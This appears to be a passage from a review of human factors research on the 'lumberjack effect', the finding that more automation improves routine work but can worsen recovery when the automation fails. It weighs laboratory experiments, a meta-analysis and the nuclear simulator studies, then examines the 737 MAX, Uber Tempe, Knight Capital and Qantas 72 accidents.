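Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included participants who were not students. Two of the four used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on an imagined future task. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. They argue that results from tasks students can learn in a few hours may not apply to complex work. They also think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so collecting more laboratory data would not make the predictions reliable.

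Wickens and colleagues accept that the shortage of professionals was an obvious drawback, but add that aviation accident and incident reports often point to the same problems that the laboratory experiments found. Accident reports show that these problems can occur among experienced people doing real work, but not how often, because investigators rarely write reports about the times when a crew recovered without difficulty.

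Experiments with students are a good way to test whether a feature of the automation can change performance, because an experimenter can recruit enough people, assign them to systems at random and keep everything else the same. However, the size of the effect may be different in a hospital, where clinicians have years of practice and colleagues to ask, but also other patients to look after.

Experiments with professionals in realistic simulators can show whether an effect survives training, teamwork and proper procedures. Their main weakness is that few crews are available, which makes a finding of no effect hard to interpret. The nuclear experiment had eight crews. Even if seven of them had performed worse with more automation, a test that counts only the direction of each difference would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05. If automation made no difference, the probability of a split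 at least that uneven would be 0.07. Tests that also use the size of the differences can be more sensitive. Jamieson and Skraaning later reanalysed the results with data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on performance after failures.

Evidence from experts sometimes agrees with laboratory findings. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and the results supported some of those findings.

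Realism also limits what an experimenter can measure. In a simple simulation, the experimenter can pause the task, blank the screens and ask people what is happening, which is a common way to measure situation awareness. Pausing a realistic simulator disrupts the work it is supposed to reproduce. Jamieson and Skraaning instead asked crews after each scenario how important various plant readings had been, and compared their answers with experts' answers. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed.

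## Does recovery get worse as automation does more?

The lumberjack effect predicts that people will do better with more automation while it works, and worse when it goes wrong. Researchers have tested the second half of this prediction in two main ways. In some experiments the automation gives wrong advice, and the operator has to notice and reject it. In others it stops working, and the operator has to do the whole job by hand. The evidence that more automation makes wrong advice harder to reject is stronger than the evidence that it makes a breakdown harder to handle.

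### Wrong advice to pilots and commanders

Ice on an aircraft changes how it flies, but pilots find the change hard to sense, and ordinary icing sensors detect only the ice, not its effect. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a planned system that would estimate the effect from the aircraft's behaviour, switch on the ice protection and, in severe icing, adjust the flight controls. The estimate can be wrong, because in the paper's simulations long waves of rising and sinking air could reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice.

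In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how pilots would use information from such a system. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do. The status display automated information analysis, and the command display also automated decision selection.

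Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots handled the icing worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), most of the drop in performance came from pilots following the aid when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

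The comparison is useful because the two displays differed by only one stage. Pilots with the status display still had to work out a response, which gave them another chance to notice that the diagnosis did not fit. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, so the direction of the result is more informative than its exact size.

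Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 in a simulated military command task. They compared an aid that only organised information with three that supported the decision to different degrees. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every aid improved performance when its advice was accurate, but inaccurate advice made decisions less accurate than they were without any aid. The loss was greatest when the aid recommended one specific option as the best, which suggests that the level of automation matters even within the decision stage. A nurse given one recommended treatment, rather than a list of three, can accept it without comparing options.

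### A simulated life-support system

Manzey and colleagues went further by including an aid that could carry out the actions itself. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated space capsule, in which a computer kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. When a fault occurred, the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which either the student or the aid had to control the affected subsystem. Students also had to record carbon dioxide readings every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

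The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 14. One group did everything by hand. A second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and a third had an aid that also listed the right actions. The fourth had an aid that did both and then carried out the actions if the student confirmed the plan.

After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. They all worked by hand in the first block. The three aided groups used their aids in the next three blocks, and the fourth block included a seventh fault that the aids misdiagnosed. In the fifth block, everyone worked by hand again.

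| Result | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the correct repair, with the aid working | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range, with the aid working | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen by hand, last block compared with first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

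With a working aid, all three groups diagnosed almost every fault correctly, up from 81–86% in the first block. The students whose aid also carried out actions were the fastest.

Wrong advice misled many students, but the proportion did not rise with the degree of automation. The proportions misled in the three aided groups (43%, 50% and 36%) did not differ significantly. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault itself was not especially difficult. The three aids may still not have been equally safe, because a large effect in either direction could have gone undetected in groups this small. The error rate was 14 percentage points lower in the group whose aid acted than in the group that received advice, but with 14 students in each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51 points lower to 22 points higher.

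The students' mouse clicks showed how they made these mistakes. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. If they are right, a hospital could not rely on a log showing that a nurse had opened the patient's chart before approving a treatment.

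After the return to manual work, performance got worse on only one measure, control of the oxygen level. Control got slightly worse in the group whose aid had carried out the actions, but improved in the two groups that had received a diagnosis or advice and acted themselves. When the researchers pooled those two groups and compared them with the other group, the difference was significant, although they called the evidence weak. Accuracy of diagnosis did not change significantly between the first and last blocks, and the students diagnosed faults faster, probably because they had practised.

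This result makes sense, because students lost ground only at the task they had stopped doing. It probably understates the loss, because the students used their aids for only two hours, soon after learning the task. That is long enough to miss some practice but not to lose an established skill.

### An experiment that points the other way

Lorenz, Di Nocera, Röttger and Parasuraman used an earlier version of the same simulation in 2002. They compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also carried out the actions unless the participant vetoed them. After the automation failed completely, people who had used the more automated aid did better by hand. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses, which may have kept them familiar with the system.

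Manzey and colleagues point to two problems with this comparison, either of which could have affected the result. The veto aid gave people a fixed time to object, so the groups worked under different time pressure. Performance also improved strongly with practice.

The time limit may still help explain why the two experiments disagree. In the later one, the aid waited for the student's approval while the oxygen drifted, which gave students a reason to approve quickly. They spent less time checking than students who received only a diagnosis. With a fixed veto interval, people gain less by hurrying and may use the time to check. No experiment has separated these explanations. If the time limit does explain the disagreement, how people approve or veto an action could affect recovery as much as the number of stages automated. Even then, a veto might not be safer in practice, because a nurse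 who is with another patient cannot use the interval.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Experiments of this size rarely settle a question alone. The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments included every experiment described so far, and two of its four analysts had worked on the life-support experiment. The analysts used Kendall's tau (τ) to measure how closely the ranking by degree of automation agreed with the ranking by performance.

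To calculate τ, take every possible pair of systems in an experiment. A pair agrees if people performed better with the more automated system, and disagrees if they performed worse. It ties if the difference was not statistically significant. When no two systems have the same degree of automation,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(all pairs × pairs that do not tie)

τ is 1 if performance rises at every step in automation and −1 if it falls at every step. The three aids in the life-support experiment make three pairs. On return to manual work, the diagnosis and advice aids tied, and the aid that acted was worse than both. With no rises and two falls, τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82, the value in the meta-analysis.

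The analysts averaged τ across the experiments that reported each measure:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | *p*, one-tailed | *p*, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 0.098 |

Here *p* is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if automation made no difference. The analysts used one-tailed tests, which count only averages in the predicted direction. This is legitimate when researchers have made a prediction in advance, and the lumberjack effect was an old idea by 2014. But a two-tailed test, which also allows for more automation helping recovery, doubles each *p*. With either test, *p* is well below the usual threshold of 0.05 for the benefit to routine performance, but for the harm to return-to-manual performance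 and situation awareness it is below 0.05 only with the one-tailed test.

The return-to-manual average is also sensitive to single experiments. The nine values were −1, −0.84, −0.82, −0.41, −0.33, 0, 0, 0.03 and 0.33. The two experiments by Lorenz and colleagues supplied both −0.33 and 0.33. Each value counted equally, however many people took part. Without the experiment that scored −1, the average would be −0.25, and the one-tailed *p* would rise to between 0.06 and 0.07. The general direction would stay the same, since five of the nine experiments found that recovery got worse with more automation and only one found that it got better.

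The figures for situation awareness are harder to interpret because they combine different kinds of evidence. Some experimenters asked people what was happening, while others inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

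Because τ is based on ranks, an average of −0.337 describes how consistently performance fell as automation increased. It does not measure how far performance fell, so it does not mean that recovery became 34% worse. If an experiment compares only two systems, τ can only be 1, 0 or −1, so even a small loss scores −1 if it is significant.

Designers need the size of the effect to decide whether more automation is worth having. Suppose a more automated system saves an amount of time *G* each time it works, and adds a delay *L* each time it goes wrong. If it goes wrong with probability *p*, it saves time on average when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, or

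*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

For example, a pump that acts on its own might treat patients 40 seconds sooner when it is right. If each error takes nurses an extra minute to correct, the pump saves time overall if it is wrong less than 40% of the time. If each error takes an extra ten minutes, the limit is about 6%. Both pumps could have the same τ. The calculation also assumes that every second matters equally, and a hospital might reject even the better pump if a single long delay could kill a patient.

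### The boundary between analysis and action

The analysts also looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. The most important one they found was the boundary between information analysis and decision selection. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of it, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual. The analysts suggested that people who choose an action themselves stay more aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them.

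The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. The life-support experiment scored −0.82, and a 2011 experiment by the same three researchers scored −1. In the life-support experiment, students who received only a diagnosis and students who also received advice did equally well when they returned to manual work. Performance dropped one step past this boundary, when the aid carried out the actions.

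The experiments on wrong advice provide better support for the boundary. An aid's errors hurt the performance of Sarter and Schroeder's pilots and the participants in the command task more when the aid recommended a decision than when it only supplied information. The meta-analysis's average for return to manual includes neither result, because nobody in those experiments had to resume a task after a breakdown. There may therefore be two boundaries, one where adding a recommendation makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and another where handing over the action makes them worse at carrying it out themselves.

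Earlier researchers had recommended a medium degree of automation as the best compromise, but the analysts found no sign in their meta-analysis of a level below which adding automation did no harm. They advised designers who are seriously concerned about how well people return to manual control to keep them involved in both choosing and carrying out actions. The life-support experiment supports keeping people involved in carrying out actions, although the evidence of harm from automating that step comes from one measure in one group of 14 students.

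### Workload, age and expertise

The lumberjack effect might be stronger for some people or tasks than for others. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise, the number of tasks or the design of the display changed the effect, but it included so few experiments that it could have detected only a large influence.

Textor (2020) examined age and workload in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*. In an earlier experiment by Pak and colleagues, a reliable aid had helped older adults, but they did no worse when it failed. This was surprising because older people tend to have less working memory, which they need when they suddenly have to do a complex task themselves. Textor suspected that the earlier task had been too easy and its automation too limited. She gave younger and older adults a taxi dispatching task with three aids, one that analysed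 information and two that provided medium or high decision support.

Both age groups did worse when the aid was unreliable, and older adults' performance dropped no more than younger adults'. The drop appeared only when workload was low, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that people rely on automation most when they are busy. Textor describes the drop as the lumberjack effect, but that effect also requires the drop to grow as automation does more.

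Automation errors affect professionals too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation, and that their performance fell significantly when it was imperfect. In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 experienced controllers also did better with a conflict detection aid that worked. They tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14). Neither result shows whether controllers recover worse as the degree of automation increases.

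Jamieson and Skraaning focused their criticism on this gap. They looked separately at the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's measured return-to-manual performance, and its τ was 0. Results for routine performance ranged from −0.82 to 1. On these results, the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence about how professionals take over after a breakdown.

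### The nuclear simulator studies

Jamieson and Skraaning reached this position after many years of work on nuclear plants. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists a series of simulator studies, starting in 1997, on trust, types of automation, teamwork and automated procedures. Most took place at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

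The main dispute concerns the experiment in which a relief valve stuck open. Jamieson and Skraaning designed it to test the lumberjack model's predictions with expert operators doing realistic work. Eight crews of three used four versions of a system that automated their operating procedures to different degrees. Each scenario began with a test of 16 valves, one of which failed. The test lasted about half an hour and was followed by a disturbance, such as a leak or a stopped cooling pump, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. During both the disturbance and the shutdown, the open valve could cool the reactor too quickly and let coolant escape unless the crew closed a second valve in the same line.

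More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness improved significantly with more automation (*p* = 0.01), the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The level of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores. But the operators reported cooperating less well with the more automated versions and feeling more out of the loop.

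### Was the experiment an adequate test?

Wickens and colleagues objected that only the valve had failed and that the experiment did not measure normal operation. An earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning gives this objection some support. It adds an unpublished experiment they ran, also with licensed operators and four levels of procedure automation, to the results from the meta-analysis. For that experiment, the table lists a τ of 0 for routine performance and leaves the return-to-manual column empty. An experiment without a return-to-manual measure may show how crews cope with a plant fault, but it cannot contradict the finding that people do worse when the automation itself is gone.

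The small number of crews was another concern. In the reanalysis that added two more scenarios, the effects of automation on response time and performance were far from significant (*p* = 0.78 and 0.70). Jamieson and Skraaning calculated that this larger analysis had a statistical power of 0.94, or a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This is a strong reply to the claim that they had too little data, though a smaller effect could still exist.

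Loft suggested a way to make such results more informative. A high *p* shows only that researchers failed to find an effect. A Bayes factor compares two explanations directly:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is an effect

A factor of 10 would mean that the results were ten times as likely without an effect as with one, which is strong evidence that automation made no difference. A factor near 1 would mean that the results did not favor either possibility. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the factor depends on subjective assumptions made beforehand, such as how large an effect to expect. It does, but researchers could report the factor for several assumptions so that readers can see whether the conclusion changes.

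The measure of situation awareness, a questionnaire about the importance of eight plant readings, attracted the most criticism. Endsley argued that the scores could reflect hindsight, because the crews might have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve had mattered throughout the scenario, and that experts keep updating their understanding as they work. Jamieson and Skraaning had based the questionnaire on an eye-tracking measure that had correlated moderately with a standard test of awareness in two earlier studies. Those correlations support the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire.

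Endsley also doubted the result because the confidence intervals for the four versions overlapped. Jamieson and Skraaning were right on this point, because every crew used every version and the question is whether each crew's score changed between versions. Suppose one crew scores 50 with the first version and 55 with the second, while another crew scores 80 and then 85. The ranges of scores for the two versions overlap heavily, even though both crews improved by the same amount.

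Another disagreement was about distraction. Endsley argued that automation can improve people's awareness by freeing their attention, but that the benefit tends to disappear when other tasks compete for that attention. She described the nuclear crews as having no competing tasks, which would explain their good results. Jamieson and Skraaning said this was wrong because the crews had to diagnose several problems that built up in parallel. But those problems all concerned the plant, so the experiment did not test the kind of distraction a nurse faces when an automated pump gives her time to look after a different patient.

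Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' doubts about the more automated versions deserved more weight. Loft agreed, because experts often know that a sudden problem would overload them before it has happened. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation could produce the same doubts. Either explanation is possible, so the doubts are a good reason to test the system under harder conditions, but they are not evidence that the crews performed worse.

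### Is the prediction too flexible?

Endsley's broadest defence was that more automation raises the chance of serious problems but does not cause them every time, so a few experiments without the lumberjack effect do not refute it. She listed several conditions that could have protected the nuclear crews, including displays that made the automation's behaviour clear. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the published model predicts, without such exceptions, that performance after failures falls as automation increases. In their view, its supporters should either demonstrate the effect in realistic settings or change the model.

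A claim about probability can be true but hard to test. If researchers can explain every negative result afterwards by pointing to good displays or a lack of distraction, the prediction gives designers little help. Endsley had evidence for citing these conditions, since earlier experiments had linked both to better recovery. However, the model does not specify before an experiment which conditions will remove the effect.

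Gawron also cited evidence from 26 aviation accidents and incidents in her review, 58% of which she classified as involving operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases do not show that the problems increase with the degree of automation, because showing that would require comparable figures for flights with less automation.

The two sides may be describing different situations. In the nuclear simulator, the automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew had a sign that something needed attention. In the icing and command experiments, the aid kept giving plausible but wrong advice. More automation could easily make the second kind of problem worse without affecting the first. If so, the nuclear results are reassuring about automation that stops when it meets a fault, but not about automation that presents a wrong diagnosis as certain.

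Automation that has already begun to act on a wrong diagnosis presents a harder problem, and none of these experiments measured how people stop and reverse a wrong action that is under way. The aids for pilots and commanders only gave advice. The most automated life-support aid waited for approval. The one that Lorenz and colleagues used allowed a veto, and then failed completely as a test of how people coped without it. A hospital that wanted to know whether nurses could stop and reverse an automated pump's wrong action would have to infer the answer from people who rejected bad advice or took over from a machine that had stopped.

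## What happens when operators cannot recover?

Accidents provide some of the evidence that the experiments lack, because in accidents the automation has often begun to act before anyone tries to stop it. Official investigators have documented four such cases in detail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and a financial firm's trading system lost more than $460 million. In the fourth, an Airbus dived twice without a command from its pilots, who landed it safely.

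### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to lift the nose when the angle of attack is already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing stalls if it gets too high. Boeing countered the tendency with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the American agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original MCAS acted when three conditions held:

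- The autopilot was off.
- The flaps were fully in.
- The reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was above a threshold.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The error therefore began in information acquisition. MCAS then worked as programmed and moved the stabiliser in response to the false reading.

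The pilots had no display of the angle of attack. The control column was shaking, which normally warns of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The first officer asked an air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The crew countered the movement, and MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which removed one of the conditions for MCAS to act. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died.

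Small shortfalls in correction add up when automation keeps repeating an action. If a crew reverses 90% of each nose-down movement, the uncorrected remainders after 20 movements equal two full movements.

A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After the stabiliser had moved several times, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. He reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, and he disconnected it again. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Afterwards, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the written defect entry was incomplete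 and that the fault remained for the next crew.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for 737 MAX pilots, who were to use the cutout switches in such a case and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 gave a reading 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. When MCAS lowered the nose again, he fully reversed that second movement, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, probably used them.

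The switches stopped MCAS but did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. The switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, which was the easiest way to move the stabiliser back. About 32 seconds before the crash, the recorder captured two brief nose-up commands, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft pitched down and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

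Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure. The company tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face a shaking column or conflicting instruments. On each of the three real flights, one faulty sensor caused both the unwanted movement and the alarms that the crew had to handle at the same time. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

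Those assumptions also led Boeing to rate unwanted MCAS action as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A less severe rating means less strict safety requirements, so the design gave pilots less protection if they did not respond as assumed.

Van Paassen and colleagues point out that the sensor indicated a high angle of attack from the start of each flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A person with access to the reading could have compared it with the aircraft's motion and inferred that the sensor was faulty, but MCAS had no such check.

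After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. The company also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. Because MCAS acts only once, the crew no longer has to correct the same error every few seconds if a false reading gets past the sensor comparison.

### The Tempe crash

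On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own driving software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

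| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
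| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and begins a one-second hold on braking |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, so the first error was in information analysis. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road, but the software treated her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers trained for such crossings with motorised dummies.

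Uber chose to make the car wait one second before responding to any hazard that required very hard braking, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver that the wait had begun. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. This design reduced the harm from false alarms but relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, and in this one she had a fifth of a second's warning.

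The software also limited how quickly the brakes could build up force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit in place, removing the wait so that braking began 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. Uber later removed the wait and quadrupled the build-up limit, which would have cut the impact speed to the low 20s. It also changed the software to keep an object's history. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash.

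The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. Nothing blocked her view of the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

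Uber had removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking during tests because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other, and the car could not prioritise between braking commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of staff in each car from two to one.

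### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its customers decided what to buy and sell, and its software split their orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the software made an error of action implementation by carrying out 212 customer orders over and over.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the error to an incomplete update. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once activated this function, so they activated it again. The function was supposed to stop when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed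 trades and had not tested the function since.

In about 45 minutes the system made more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost the firm more than $460 million.

Signs of trouble had appeared before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring display had no automatic alarms, did not show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

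Technology staff then looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders still carried the marker, so these servers also began running the old function, which made the problem worse. Removing a recent change is a common way to repair software, and the new code was the most obvious recent change. But the staff had the wrong explanation for the fault, much as the Air Transat pilots did when they opened the crossfeed valve.

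Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses from growing whichever explanation was right. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect. Part of the reason for the delay may be that a firm that stops trading unnecessarily loses business and lets its customers down.

An automatic limit could have acted much sooner than a person. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

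### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false readings. These units supply measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) concluded that the unit had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false readings began, and the captain took control. Code7700's *Case Study Qantas 72*, which draws on the ATSB's account, says that caution messages began to appear within another five seconds. Most of the warnings were false.

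Unlike the original MCAS, the Airbus compared readings from several sources. Its flight control computers normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack values and checked them against the third. If either of the first two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method worked well for a single false reading but could fail if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. Two minutes after the fault began, a false reading got through this way and the computers commanded a dive. The error began in information acquisition and reached the controls because of a flaw in information analysis.

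The nose dropped to about 8 degrees below level, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. In a second, milder dive less than three minutes later, the aircraft lost about 400 feet.

The captain, Kevin Sullivan, a former US Navy fighter pilot, told AIN (2017) that he pulled the sidestick back almost as far as it would go during the first dive and got no response. According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, the stick had no effect at first in either dive, but the aircraft soon responded normally. The crew flew by hand to Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

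AIN credited Sullivan's experience alone with keeping the aircraft out of the ocean. The ATSB also judged the crew's response timely and appropriate, but it considered a worse outcome from this flaw very unlikely. The ATSB's view explains the aircraft's survival more convincingly, because the command was brief, the pilots regained control, and they had seven miles of height in which to recover.

The crew also did not need to explain the fault to recover. Investigators could not establish what triggered it in three years, so the pilots could hardly have worked it out in flight. They could still see that the nose had dropped, raise it again and divert to the nearest suitable airport in case of another dive.

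No pilot could have reacted in time to protect the people in the cabin. At least 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened when the aircraft first dived, and passengers without belts were injured more often and more severely. Fastened belts helped because they worked without anyone having to detect or correct the error.

### Comparing the four cases

| | 737 MAX | Tempe | Knight Capital | Qantas 72 |
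|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Moving trim and heavy controls, among many other warnings | A visible pedestrian, but almost no warning from the car | Growing positions, with no alarm and no clear source | An obvious dive, among many false warnings |
| Time | Minutes in all, but only seconds between movements | Two to four seconds for an attentive driver | 45 minutes, with trades piling up from the start | Too little to prevent the first dive, but plenty to recover from it |
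| Authority | Pilots could reverse the trim or disconnect it | The driver could steer or brake at any moment | Staff could disconnect the system, but had no clear guidance on when | The stick had no effect at first, then worked normally |
| Reversibility | Possible while enough height remained | None after impact | Knight could close the positions, but only at a loss | Pilots could regain height, but not undo injuries |

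The 737 MAX pilots could stop MCAS at any time, but this authority was not enough for them to recover. The Qantas captain briefly had less control over his aircraft than they had over theirs, but it lost less than 2% of its height in the first dive, which ended after a single short command. The 737 MAX crews were much closer to the ground, and MCAS paused for only five seconds before acting again.

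Having more time was not enough for Knight's staff to recover either. They had 45 minutes, far longer than the Tempe driver, but spent it looking for the cause while the losses grew. More time would have helped only if they had used it to disconnect the system or had found the right explanation.

The cases also differ in how easily the operators could detect the wrong action. The Qantas dive was impossible to miss. The Tempe car's wrong action was to carry on at nearly the same speed, so a driver looking at her phone would have felt nothing unusual.

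### Impossible recovery and missed recovery

When an operator fails to recover from an error, recovery was impossible if nobody in their position could have completed it before the harm became irreversible. Otherwise, it was possible but not achieved. The time condition helps to distinguish these cases by comparing the time needed to notice, explain and correct the error with the time available. Whether recovery is possible can change as an accident unfolds.

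The Tempe car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian. The safety driver was looking down when that time ran out. She looked up about one second before impact, and the NTSB concluded that she could no longer avoid the collision.

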